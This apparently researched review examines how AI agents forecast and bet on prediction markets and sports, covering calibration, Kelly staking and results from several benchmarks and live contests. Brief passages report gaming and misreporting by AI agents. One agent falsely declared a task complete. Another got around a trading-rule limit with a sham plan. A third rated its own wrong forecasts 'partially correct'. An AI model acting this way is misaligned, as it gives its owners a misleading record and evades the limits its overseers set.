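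### Overconfidence where the agent disagrees with the price

An agent can have a low average error across all questions and still be badly wrong on the ones it bets on. Suppose an agent makes 100 forecasts. On 90 of them it agrees with the price, and both are right. On the other ten it estimates a 55% chance while the price is 40 cents, and the events happen 40% of the time. If those ten are grouped separately when measuring calibration, the agent's overall calibration error is only 1.5 points, but its estimate is 15 points too high on every contract it buys.

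Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, tested whether agents' forecasts are reliable enough to act on at different stages of a market's life. Ten models forecast 150 Kalshi markets at five points between opening and close, with the price hidden. The measure was a skill score,

1 − (model's Brier score ÷ market's Brier score),

which is positive if the model beats the price. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.167 just after markets opened, and three other models also beat the price at that point. Just before the close, all ten were far behind, and Claude's score was −0.829. The late scores look worse partly because prices are then close to 0 or 1, so the market's own error is tiny and a small error by the model is large in comparison.

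Claude's estimate differed from the market price by more than 20 points in 303 cases. The outcome favoured Claude's side in 80.9% of those where the price was between 40 and 60 cents, but in only 19.8% of those where it was below 10 cents or above 90.

Winning a fifth of the time could still be profitable, since the unlikely side of those markets cost less than 10 cents. The danger is that an overconfident agent will bet too much. Suppose it puts the chance of an 8-cent contract paying out at 55% when the true chance is 20%. The agent is right to buy, but the correct Kelly stake is 13% of its bankroll. Staking the 51% implied by its own estimate would shrink the bankroll by about 17% per bet.

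Lee and colleagues give no margins of error, and the 303 cases include the same markets at several dates. They also ran the test on past markets, using a search tool restricted to earlier dates. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of research by the forecasting site Metaculus and others, warns that later information often leaks into such tests.

Web search raised every model's overall score, but it made forecasts worse in 6 of the 50 combinations of model and date. In politics, GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market without search, but its score fell to −0.484 with search. Having read more therefore does not always justify a larger bet.

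### The 2026 World Cup

Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) found the opposite of overprecision when they tested models on live events in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*. They had four models search the web and forecast all 104 matches about a day before kick-off. Each model gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and could bet up to 100 virtual dollars. The researchers used bookmakers' odds, with the profit margin removed, as a fifth forecaster.

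| Forecaster | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error on the top pick | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker odds | 0.469 | 0.807 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.806 | 0.116 | −18.1% |
| Grok | 0.471 | 0.803 | 0.097 | +10.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.473 | 0.814 | 0.111 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.483 | 0.820 | 0.068 | +3.7% |

The Brier scores are higher than those elsewhere because they add up the errors on three outcomes per match. The odds had the best Brier score, and two models had slightly better log scores than the odds, but all these differences are small for a sample of 104 matches.

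All four models were underconfident, since the result each gave the highest probability happened more often than predicted. Their probabilities followed the odds closely, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, and favourites won somewhat more often than the odds implied. The underconfidence therefore reflects this tournament's results more than a trait of the models. With so few matches, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster could have a calibration error of about 0.08.

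Claude's bets look more like overplacement. It cited the odds in every forecast, yet 58% of its bets were against the bookmaker's favourite, and those bets lost 24%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini also lost money on bets against the favourite, while Grok made only five such bets and gained 33% on them. Backing an outsider can be right if the odds are long enough, and 73 bets are too few to prove that Claude's judgement was poor. But its probabilities were nearly the same as the bookmaker's, so it was betting on very small differences. Betting a flat $100 on every favourite would have gained $1,041, more than any of the models made.

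Ding and colleagues also gave each model the final score and asked it to assess its forecast. Gemini labeled its wrong picks incorrect 86% of the time, but GPT-5.5 did so only 36% of the time and labeled most of the others "partially correct". An agent that learns from its own written reviews could therefore overestimate its record, so its owner should compute the record from the forecasts and outcomes.

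### AI forecasters against experts and markets

Most of the models in KalshiBench and *TimeSeek* date from 2025, and accuracy has improved since then. ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, several systems, including those of Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same problem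 among its caveats.

Metaculus pits professional forecasters against AI bots on new questions. In the second quarter of 2025, its team of professionals beat a team of the best bots by 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead was 0.26 points in summer 2026, which could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Alexander (2026) judges in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people and that general models are about six months behind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, changed his mind within a year about how close AI was to human performance, but he still finds the agents "sometimes too confident in their reasoning".

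A system can match the best human forecasters and still have no edge over the market price. On half of ForecastBench's questions, forecasters receive a market price that is ten days old when forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, found that 442 were significantly less accurate than the market and that none was significantly more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is slightly unfair to the entries because it uses the price on the due date, which was newer than the one in the prompt. But three quarters of the entries on the leaderboard did no better than someone who copied the old price.

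Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the strongest candidates for a real edge, with Brier scores better than the due-date price's by 0.022 and 0.017. Other people had singled out both before Dominus ran the tests, so the correction for running 527 tests matters less for them. Five of the 18 AI forecasters in the earlier simulation of proper betting also beat the price, by smaller margins.

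Studies that include older models are less favourable to AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Prediction Markets*, Halldórsson (2026) found that Polymarket was more accurate than every model and combination tested. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) covers 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026. It reports that models added almost no information beyond the price in heavily traded markets, and that larger models did no better.

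An owner needs a long record to tell whether a particular agent beats the market. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, calculate that it takes about 350 settled forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a Brier advantage of 0.02. The number required is inversely proportional to the square of the advantage, so detecting an advantage of 0.005 would take about 5,600.

### Recalibration on past questions

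A common correction, Platt scaling, adjusts each forecast with two numbers fitted to past results:

ln(new odds) = a + b × ln(old odds).

If a is 0 and b is 0.5, the adjustment takes the square root of the odds. A 90% forecast has odds of 9, which become 3, so the new forecast is 75%. A value of b above 1 makes forecasts more extreme, which helps an underconfident forecaster.

According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, this correction improved the Brier scores of bots on Metaculus by 0.016 on yes/no questions. In another study, it lowered a system's score from 0.0999 to 0.0934, slightly better than a human crowd's 0.0952, though nobody had applied the same correction to the crowd's forecasts.

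Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use a standard formula that shows how much recalibration can achieve:

Brier score = uncertainty of the outcomes + squared calibration error − resolution.

Resolution measures how well forecasts separate events that are likely to happen from those that aren't. The two calibrated forecasters in the first section, who scored 0.24 and 0.15, differed only in resolution. Recalibration can remove calibration error, but it doesn't help a forecaster tell events apart. For Claude's KalshiBench forecasts, replacing the forecasts in each group with that group's observed frequency would lower the Brier score from 0.227 to about 0.207, and some of that improvement would come from fitting chance variation in the data.

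The correction also has to suit the questions and the model. Pulling forecasts towards 50%, as the KalshiBench results would suggest, would have made the World Cup forecasts worse. A correction can also become out of date when the model is upgraded. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested models on 3,000 settled Polymarket questions without search. Claude Opus 4.6 had a slightly but significantly worse Brier score than Opus 4.1, and on 34 geopolitical questions Opus 4.6 scored 0.229 and Opus 4.1 scored 0.102.

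A simpler safeguard is to cap extreme forecasts. In a Metaculus survey of bot makers, prize winners who did this tended to score higher than those who didn't, though the caps may not have been the reason. A Kelly bettor who estimates a 99% chance that a 90-cent contract will pay out would stake 90% of the bankroll, and capping the estimate at 95% would reduce the stake to 50%.

### Averaging several forecasts

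Averaging removes the part of the error that differs from one forecast to the next. If several forecasts have the same typical error and each pair's errors have a correlation of r, the average of k forecasts has a typical error of

(typical error of one) × √(r + (1 − r)/k).

If each forecast has an error of 8 points and the errors have a correlation of 0.6, averaging five forecasts reduces the error to 6.6 points, and averaging more can't reduce it below 6.2. Models tend to fail on the same questions. Li and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.62 between different models' squared errors on events after the training cutoff the study used.

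In *TimeSeek*, the best pair of models had a skill score of −0.041, which was better than the best single model's −0.068 but still behind the market. Adding weak forecasters can make a combined forecast worse. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 Metaculus bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, while the ten best were almost level.

An agent that runs the same model five times may also mistake agreement between the runs for accuracy. All five could make the same error, so the agent would be overprecise if it used their spread as its error margin.

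### Training on outcomes

Developers can also train a model on questions whose outcomes are already known. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Foresight-32B, a small model trained this way, had a better Brier score on Metaculus questions (0.179) than the much larger Qwen3-235B without such training (0.211). Training also raised the open model gpt-oss-120b to the level of Gemini 3 Pro in a test on past questions. The review found no model trained this way that matched the best models available at the time.

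A single outcome is a noisy training signal. If an event has a 40% chance, the outcome is recorded as 1 or 0, typically about 49 percentage points from the true probability, while a good market price might be off by 2 points. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better results from training on the prices of heavily traded markets than on outcomes. But a model that learns to reproduce market prices gives a bettor no reason to bet against them. Imitating a crowd can also make forecasts worse. When Metaculus optimised a prompt to match its community's forecasts, the new prompt scored better against those forecasts but worse on live questions.

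### Showing the model the price

Giving a model the market price improves its accuracy more than any of these methods. ForecastBench runs its own simple models on the same questions with and without the price, and scores them on an index where always forecasting 50% gets a score of 50. Dominus found the median score rose from 51.5 to 68.1 when the models saw the price. Copying the price would have scored 70.9, so the models on average made their forecasts worse by departing from it.

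This is a bad sign for an agent that bets on the difference between its estimate and a price it has already seen. An agent can instead write down its estimate before it looks at the price, then combine the two using a weight fitted to its past forecasts. Halldórsson tried such a combination. In some cases it matched the market on the data used to fit it, but it failed on new data.

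## What AI agents did when they were given money to bet

Calibration tests score an agent's probabilities, but an agent with money also has to pick its bets, set the stakes and place the orders without mistakes. Since late 2025, several groups have given language models real or simulated money and let them bet or trade without a person approving each decision. Most of the agents lost money, and bad forecasts were only part of the reason.

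### A season of football betting

In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues had five models each bet through the 2023–24 English Premier League season five times. Each run covered 120 matchdays and started with the same bankroll, scaled to £100,000. The agent saw bookmakers' odds from shortly before kick-off and could bet on a home win, a draw, an away win, or whether a match would have more or fewer than 2.5 goals. It had match records going back to 1993 and could write and run programs. After each matchday it received the results and new player statistics.

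The odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so someone betting at random would lose about 5% of the money staked. The last column of the table shows how much worse each model's log score was than that of the odds, on the bets it placed.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Runs ending in ruin | Bets per run | Log score compared with the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
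| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 | 115 | 0.016 worse |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 | 202 | 0.016 worse |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 | 221 | 0.054 worse |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 | 360 | 0.068 worse |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 | 178 | 0.080 worse |

Every model lost money on average. Three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six ended with nothing. The table leaves out models that mostly failed to finish a season in an earlier version of the test. One of them, Grok 4.20, twice declared the task complete before the season ended and went bankrupt in its third run.

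People found the task hard too. A person with two years' experience with football models took a week to build one and gained 5.1% on 39 bets. According to that model's probabilities, the 39 bets had a 38% chance of losing money overall. An AI researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. A standard statistical method from 1997 lost 15.4%, which was better than three of the five AI models.

### Forecasts worse than the odds

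The models with the worst forecasts lost the most money. By the growth identity, when a full Kelly bettor bets at fair odds, the log of its bankroll changes on each bet by its log score minus the market's. Trailing the market by an average of 0.016 would cost about 1.6% of the bankroll per bet and leave roughly a sixth of it after 115 bets. GPT-5.4 kept 92% of its money on average because it staked far less than full Kelly.

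The gap is probably larger on the bets agents placed than on all the matches they forecast. In one run, GPT-5.4 measured its model's log score at 0.974, against 0.971 for the odds, a gap of only 0.003. The winner's curse would produce this pattern. However, the 0.003 gap comes from a single run, while the 0.016 gap is an average over five.

The agents were at a disadvantage partly because they did not see the announced line-ups and late injuries, which are reflected in the odds just before kick-off. Newly promoted teams were another problem. Luton had not played in the top division since 1992, so the agents' data contained no Premier League matches for the club. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agents had no general method for handling promoted teams. In one run, Kimi estimated a 233% return from backing Sheffield United because its model used the club's winning record across all eras.

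Most agents had tested their strategies on earlier seasons and found a profit. In seven runs, information that should have been hidden leaked into those tests or into the forecasts. Claude's most profitable run had a backtest return of 9,858%, because the agent had calibrated its model on the same data it used for testing. Splitting the data carelessly can also inflate test results. According to EconoTimes' *Random Validation Days Inflated AI Trading Scores, Everesteer Tests Show*, in 26 of 28 runs, AI agents that traded futures scored much higher on randomly chosen days than in private tests. Testing in date order narrowed the gap.

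### Bad staking

Nearly every agent discussed Kelly's rule, but many did not use it. In nine runs the agent followed no consistent rule for sizing its bets, and in seven it wrote code to calculate Kelly stakes but never ran it.

In one run, a Kimi agent wrote a correct function for quarter Kelly but never called it, because it kept formatting its commands wrongly and about fifty in a row failed. Then a malformed command placed about £114,000, 98% of the bankroll, on the match between Burnley and Luton, and the agent lost the bet. Before that, it had been about 16% ahead for the season. Quarter Kelly never stakes more than 25% of the bankroll, so using the function would have prevented a loss this large. A stake limit in the betting tool would also have prevented it, whatever the agent wrote.

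Claude usually staked only a fraction of the Kelly amount, but that offers limited protection against a very bad estimate. In one run, Claude's model gave Burnley a 40.1% chance of beating Manchester City, the reigning champions, on the opening day, while the odds implied 12.5%. The full Kelly stake would have been about 32% of the bankroll, and Claude staked a quarter of that. By the averaging argument, this equals the full Kelly stake for a 19% chance, which was still far too optimistic if the odds were right. Claude also bet on the draw and on a low-scoring game. It lost all three bets, which totaled 12.7% of its bankroll.

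On another Burnley fixture, Claude noticed that the apparent edge was implausible given the team's players, but it followed its model anyway because that was the approach it had chosen. The instructions may have encouraged this. To stop agents from using their memory of the season's results, the researchers told them to follow fixed rules, not intuition, and threatened to ban any that disobeyed. But Claude could have changed the rules for promoted teams without breaking that instruction. One GLM-5 run did so for Luton, though it continued to bet on Burnley and Sheffield United.

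Gemini's three bankrupt runs failed in different ways. In one, it placed 13 bets on a single matchday, worth 38% of its bankroll in total. In another, it loosened its criteria until it accepted bets with an expected loss of up to 10%. In the third, it staked a fixed amount, about 4.5% of the original bankroll, however much money it had left. A bettor with fixed stakes can lose the whole bankroll in a long enough losing streak, whereas one who always stakes a small share of the current bankroll can lose nearly everything but never quite reaches zero.

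The models with the worst forecasts also tended to stake badly, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from staking alone. Grady and colleagues had betting experts write a 52-point checklist of good practice in both forecasting and staking. About 55% of the runs that scored five points or less ended in ruin, compared with about 8% of those that scored between 11 and 18. When they gave Claude the checklist in advance, it lost an average of only 0.7% over three runs. Giving it more than 30 research papers on sports betting didn't help.

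### Returns by how far the agents adapted

In seven of the 25 runs, the agent never refitted its model after the season started, although new results arrived after every matchday. Grady and colleagues also sorted the runs by how much the agents changed their approach overall. Fully adaptive runs lost 11.1% on average, partly adaptive ones 49.6%, and static ones 70.0%.

These averages overstate the benefit of adapting, because the agents that adapted most were also the better forecasters. The evidence is mixed when comparing runs of the same model. The one Gemini run that refitted its model every day gained 33.7%, while the other four lost 91% on average. But Claude's most profitable run never changed its approach. GPT-5.4's most elaborate run kept switching between four betting rules based on their recent results, and lost 32.9%.

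The Claude run that lost on Burnley is stronger evidence for adapting. After the opening day, the agent worked out that its model relied too heavily on how often home teams usually win, and replaced it with one that moved its estimates towards the bookmakers' odds. The bankroll had fallen as low as 61% of its starting value, but recovered to finish almost level. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it had no edge and bet pennies for most of the season. In several runs, GLM-5 wrote accurate criticisms of its own forecasts but mostly failed to act on them.

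### Real money on Kalshi and Polymarket

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each agent could search the web, keep notes and trade every 15 to 45 minutes in a fixed selection of markets. From 9 February, the same models also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could choose any market.

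| Model | Trades on Kalshi | Settled positions won on Kalshi | Return on Kalshi | Return on Polymarket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | 30.9% | −16.0% | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 | 424 | 51.9% | −20.0% | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | 48.0% | −20.5% | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | 41.0% | −25.9% | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | 28.8% | −30.5% | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | 15.4% | −30.8% | no trades |

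No agent could put more than 15% of its account into one market, borrow money or receive more funds. These limits help explain why no account lost even a third of its value, while six of the football runs lost everything. The cap can also keep a good bet far below the Kelly fraction. If an agent correctly gives a 90% chance to an event priced at 60 cents, that fraction is 75% of its account, five times what the cap allows. The cap also did not limit the total an agent could put into related bets. Grok 4.20 was 15.5% ahead on 6 February, but on 11 February it lost 9% of its account within six hours when several related positions settled against it.

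Zhang and colleagues conclude that accuracy was the main reason some models did better than others, but the table only partly supports this. GLM-4.7 lost the least despite winning only 31% of its settled positions, and a win rate means little without the prices the agent paid. The results also come largely from weather markets, which made up between 71% and 97% of each model's settled positions, so an agent that misread weather forecasts in January could repeat the mistake dozens of times.

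The average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%, which Zhang and colleagues compare with a loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. The Kalshi figure looks too high, because the account values imply an average loss of about 12% between mid-February and 9 March. The Polymarket average counts a model that never traded as a return of zero. Without that model, the average loss is 1.4%.

That still leaves a large difference. The agents may have chosen better markets when they could choose freely, or they may just have risked less money. Grok 4.20 made only 18 trades on Polymarket. It lost money even though it won 71.4% of the positions it held to settlement, the highest rate of any model on either exchange.

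### A week of simulated trades

Simulations can cover many more markets. For *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) recorded prices, order books and news for Polymarket contracts between 6 and 12 February 2026. They asked seven models which contracts to buy and how confident they were. Each simulated trade was worth up to 10 dollars, in proportion to the model's stated confidence. They then calculated what the trades would have earned at the recorded prices, using the roughly 5,100 markets that had settled and had enough data.

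MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, made a profit of 17.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash made 6.2%. The other five models lost between 9.2% and 25.2%. Gemini picked the right side more often than MiMo (75.0% against 62.1%) but earned less. A few cheap contracts that paid out more than ten times their cost had a large effect on the returns.

Cheng and colleagues also report each model's average return per trade divided by the standard deviation of those returns. MiMo's ratio was 0.02, so even if it made 5,000 independent trades, its average return was only about 0.02 × √5,000 = 1.4 standard errors above zero. Gemini's average return was about 0.7 standard errors above zero, so both profits could easily be luck. Some of the losses are harder to explain by chance. Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-OSS-120B and MiniMax-M2.5 had ratios between −0.17 and −0.22, which put their average returns at least 12 standard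 errors below zero on the same assumption. Contracts on the same event tend to win or lose together, so the true numbers of standard errors are smaller, but probably still too large for bad luck to explain those three losses.

All seven models were very confident, with averages between 81% and 87%. MiniMax averaged 81% but picked the right side 43% of the time. Confidence hardly varied by subject, even though the models with results for each subject did well in politics and badly in crypto.

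Staking in proportion to confidence improved every model's return by 1 to 7 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were more confident in their more reliable answers. Another possible explanation is that the models were most confident about expensive contracts, which usually lose a smaller share of the money staked. As the maximum stake rose from 10 to 1,000 dollars, the two profitable models used up the cheapest offers and their returns fell sharply.

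### Trading with leverage

Alpha Arena, a contest run by the AI company Nof1, let agents take much larger risks. Six models each received 10,000 dollars of real money to trade contracts on the prices of six cryptocurrencies from 17 October to 3 November 2025. They saw prices and trading data but no news, and decided what to do every two or three minutes. The contracts allow leverage, which means taking a position larger than the money put up for it. Blockhead's *AI Models Battle in Live Crypto Trading Competition* (2025) reported that the instructions called for leverage of 10 to 20 times.

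Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trade that Claude Sonnet 4.5 made on 19 October. Claude had about 10,260 dollars and bought Bitcoin worth 67,000 dollars, 6.5 times the value of its account. If Bitcoin had fallen by about 4%, the exchange would have closed the position. Claude had also set an order to sell after a fall of 1.5%, which would have cost it about a tenth of its account. Bitcoin rose, and by the next day the account was 23% above its starting value, but Claude finished the contest with a loss of 42%.

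The table gives the final balances, which ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* took from Nof1's founder.

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% |

Early standings did not predict these results well. A few days into the contest, Blockhead reported that DeepSeek had gained over 35%. In trial runs before the contest, trading costs determined most of the result, because the agents kept taking small profits that the fees wiped out. Nof1 responded by introducing leverage and encouraging fewer, larger trades. But the exchange charges fees on the whole position, including the borrowed part. If the fee is 0.05%, a position 6.5 times the size of the account costs about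 0.3% of the account to open and the same to close.

Models that traded more often did not reliably lose more. Gemini was the most active model and Grok usually the least, and both lost about half their money. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026) reports a similar result from a six-week test that began in April 2026. Ten models traded mainly currencies, with 100,000 dollars each. Grok 4.1 Fast made around 200 trades, while DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made more than 1,000. DeepSeek came last with a loss of 15.1%, and Claude also lost heavily. The three models with the best returns, Qwen3.5 Plus, Kimi K2.5 and Seed-2.0-Lite, each made between 500 and 800 trades. The school names Qwen, which gained 9.9%, as the winner, but elsewhere in the same announcement it says Kimi had the highest return.

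Leverage seems to have mattered more than the number of trades. DeepSeek and Gemini used relatively high leverage in the HKU test and had larger drawdowns. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small and roughly broke even.

### How to tell skill from luck

A return on a few dozen or a few hundred bets says little about skill. If an agent stakes the same amount on each bet and pays a fair price q, the return on one bet has a standard deviation of √((1 − q)/q). To see an average return of r at two standard errors above zero, the agent therefore needs about

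4(1 − q) ÷ (q × r²)

independent bets. For a return of 5% on 50-cent contracts, that is 1,600 bets. For contracts at 12.5 cents, the price the odds implied for Burnley, it is 11,200. GPT-5.4 placed 115 bets in an average football season.

A single bet can determine whether a run makes or loses money. GPT-5.4's best run gained 34.1%, but it would have ended with a small loss without one winning bet on the match between Arsenal and Aston Villa. That bet returned 10 times its stake, making a profit worth 35% of the starting bankroll.

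Repeating the same season doesn't solve this, because every run bets on the same matches. The 2023–24 season had 82 draws instead of the usual 97 or so, which hurt any agent that relied on past frequencies. Grady and colleagues resampled Claude's daily results 50,000 times and found a profit in about a third of the simulated seasons. All the simulations used results from that one season, so they cannot show how Claude would have done in a season with more draws.

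The winner of a contest is likely to have been lucky. In Alpha Arena, the six models' average return was about −30%, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. If only luck had separated them, the best model would still have gained about 14% on average. Qwen, the winner, gained 22%, which is not far above that. Qwen also took the largest positions in Nof1's trials, and large positions make both first and last place more likely. Nof1 warned that early successes might be luck and that rankings had changed from one run to the next.

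The models' ranking also changed from contest to contest. DeepSeek came second in Alpha Arena and last in the HKU test. Grok 4.20 could not complete a football season but came second on Kalshi. GLM did best on Kalshi, but its next version lost half its money on football. The contests used different versions of some models, so these reversals don't prove that the rankings were all luck, but a win in one contest is not a good reason for an owner to choose a model.

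Instructions and tools also affect the results. In 13 of the 25 football runs, agents had trouble calling the betting tools correctly, a problem that has little to do with judging odds. Nof1 found that when prices were listed newest first, several models read them in the wrong order, even with a note explaining it. After its first season, Alpha Arena moved to US shares and ran models under different sets of instructions, including a "monk" mode that stressed preserving capital. Comparing one model under several sets of instructions is a better way to measure how much of its risk-taking comes from the prompt.

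Rules that force an agent to act can distort its behaviour. In one of Nof1's trials, an agent could hold its positions at most three times in a row. Gemini 2.5 Flash got around the limit by submitting a trading plan it did not need and then going back to holding. KellyBench required at least one bet per matchday, but that rule cannot explain the models' losses, because it allowed bets of a penny. An agent that bet a penny each time would have kept more than 99% of its bankroll and beaten the average of all five models.

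It is easier to tell whether losses came from poor forecasting or bad luck when the researchers also measured the forecasts. In KellyBench, every model had a worse log score than the odds on the bets it placed, which suggests that poor forecasting contributed to the losses along with bad luck. Alpha Arena has no comparable measure, so Claude, which nearly always bet on rising prices there, could look skilled or unskilled depending on which way the market moved.

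### Profitable agents and newer models

Some agents did make money. The strongest result came from the live trial of proper betting, in which a Gemini 3 agent gained 80% on 200 dollars in 26 days. Zhang and colleagues also tested four newer models with simulated money for three days in March 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% on Polymarket, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1% there. GPT-5.4 gained 1.2% on Kalshi from only five trades. Real orders often failed because nobody would take the other side, but the simulation filled every order, so these returns have the same flaw as a backtest that makes that assumption.

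Newer models have since replaced most of those in these contests, and Wilson found that the best bots forecast almost as well as professionals. Better forecasts would have helped the football agents but would not have prevented Kimi's accidental bet. They also may not give an agent an edge if other traders use the same models.

Magis' *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* argues that public results look random because anyone with a profitable system keeps it secret. This is plausible because publishing a strategy invites others to copy it. But people who sell trading tools have an incentive to publicise a lucky run. Secrecy is a reason not to conclude from public results that AI agents can't make money, but it doesn't support any particular agent's claim to be profitable.

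An agent whose bets make money also has to cover its running costs. Grady and colleagues estimate that running a model like GPT-5.4 for one football season costs about 2,000 dollars. At the human expert's return of about 5%, an owner would need a bankroll of around 40,000 dollars to break even.

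## When to stop: losing positions and what one's own losses show

One agent in the football test almost stopped betting, while others kept betting until they ran out of money. An agent faces the same choice on a smaller scale whenever a contract it holds falls in price. If its estimate hasn't changed, the contract now looks like an even better bargain.

### When the price moves against the agent

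In the running example, the agent puts the chance at 55% and spends 250 of its 1,000 dollars on 625 Yes contracts at 40 cents. If the price then falls to 30 cents, the contracts are worth 187.50 dollars and the bankroll is 937.50. The apparent edge grows from 15 cents to 25, and the Kelly fraction from 25% to (0.55 − 0.30) ÷ 0.70, or 36%. Under Kelly's rule the agent should now hold 1,116 contracts, so it buys 491 more. The table shows what happens if the price keeps falling and the agent never revises its estimate.

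| Price | Bankroll | Contracts held after buying | Money left if the event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | $1,000 | 625 | $750 |
| 30 cents | $938 | 1,116 | $603 |
| 20 cents | $826 | 1,807 | $465 |
| 10 cents | $645 | 3,226 | $323 |

At first the agent could lose a quarter of its money on this event. By the last row it could lose two thirds.

Whether the agent should buy more depends on why the price fell. If a trader who needed cash sold a large holding in a thin market, the fall is not evidence about the event, so the estimate should stay at 55% and buying 491 more contracts is right. Buying is also right if the price fell on news that the agent had already allowed for in its 55%, because the market is only now pricing in that news.

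The price may instead have fallen on news that the agent had not seen. The market's odds went from 0.40/0.60 to 0.30/0.70, so the news multiplied them by 9/14, or about 0.64. If the news bears equally on the agent's view, the agent should multiply its own odds by the same number:

(0.55 ÷ 0.45) × (9 ÷ 14) = 0.44 ÷ 0.56.

The agent's new estimate is 44%, so the Kelly fraction is 0.14 ÷ 0.70, or 20%. A fifth of $937.50 buys 625 contracts at 30 cents, which is what the agent already holds. In general, a Kelly bettor's wealth if the event happens, divided by its wealth if the event does not, equals its own odds divided by the market's. News that multiplies the agent's odds and the market's odds by the same factor doesn't change that ratio, so the agent should neither buy nor sell.

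The agent's reason for buying may also have been wrong, for example because it misread the contract's terms. If so, its estimate should drop to the market price, and it should sell everything.

Before trading costs, the agent should therefore buy more only if its revised estimate is above 44%, and sell some if it is below. An agent that cannot tell whether the fall was noise, fresh news or a sign of its own mistake might weight the three explanations equally. Its average estimate would then be 43%, so it should, if anything, sell a few contracts. To justify buying more, it needs a specific reason to think it had already considered everything the sellers knew.

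### The bankroll as a likelihood ratio

A falling price is indirect evidence about one contract. Settled bets give more direct evidence about the agent's forecasting as a whole, and at full Kelly the bankroll itself measures that evidence. The multiplier for each bet is the agent's probability for the outcome divided by the market's, so after many bets, before fees,

current bankroll ÷ starting bankroll = (probability of all the outcomes under the agent's estimates) ÷ (probability of the same outcomes under the prices).

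The right-hand side is a likelihood ratio. If the bankroll has fallen to a tenth of its starting size, the outcomes were ten times as probable under the market's prices as under the agent's estimates, which is 10-to-1 evidence in favor of the market's prices.

Suppose the agent makes 50 separate bets like the one in the running example and wins 20 of them. That is 40%, just as the price implied. The bankroll is then

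1.375²⁰ × 0.75³⁰ ≈ 0.104

of what it was, or about a tenth.

To update their belief in the agent's model, the owner multiplies the odds they gave it at the start by this ratio. If they thought the model and the market equally likely to be right, the odds go from 1:1 to 1:10, and the chance that the model is right falls from 50% to about 9%. An owner who began 90% sure of the model would still give it a 47% chance, while one who began 10% sure, which may be more sensible given how few forecasters beat the market, would give it about 1%.

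Shafer (2021), in *Testing by betting*, proposes that scientists report evidence as a betting score. A sceptic tests a forecaster by starting with a dollar and betting against the forecasts, never risking more than they have. The betting score is the factor by which the money has grown, and Shafer shows that it is always a likelihood ratio. In his view, a score of 5 might merit attention, and 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. When an agent bets on Kalshi, the agent is the sceptic and the market is the forecaster being tested. If the agent's bankroll falls to a tenth of its starting value, a bettor who used the market's probabilities to bet against the agent's model would have scored 10.

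A low score doesn't prove that the market is right. Shafer points out that a low score favours the forecaster, here the market, only over the particular alternative that the sceptic bet on, and that the lesson may be to try a different bet. Suppose events priced at 40 cents happen 45% of the time, and an agent estimates 55%. The agent is right that the contracts are too cheap, but it greatly overestimates by how much. If it stakes full Kelly on its estimate, it loses about 1.5% of its bankroll per bet and will eventually be down to a tenth. If it had averaged its estimate with the market price and bet on 47.5%, it would have gained about 0.4% per bet.

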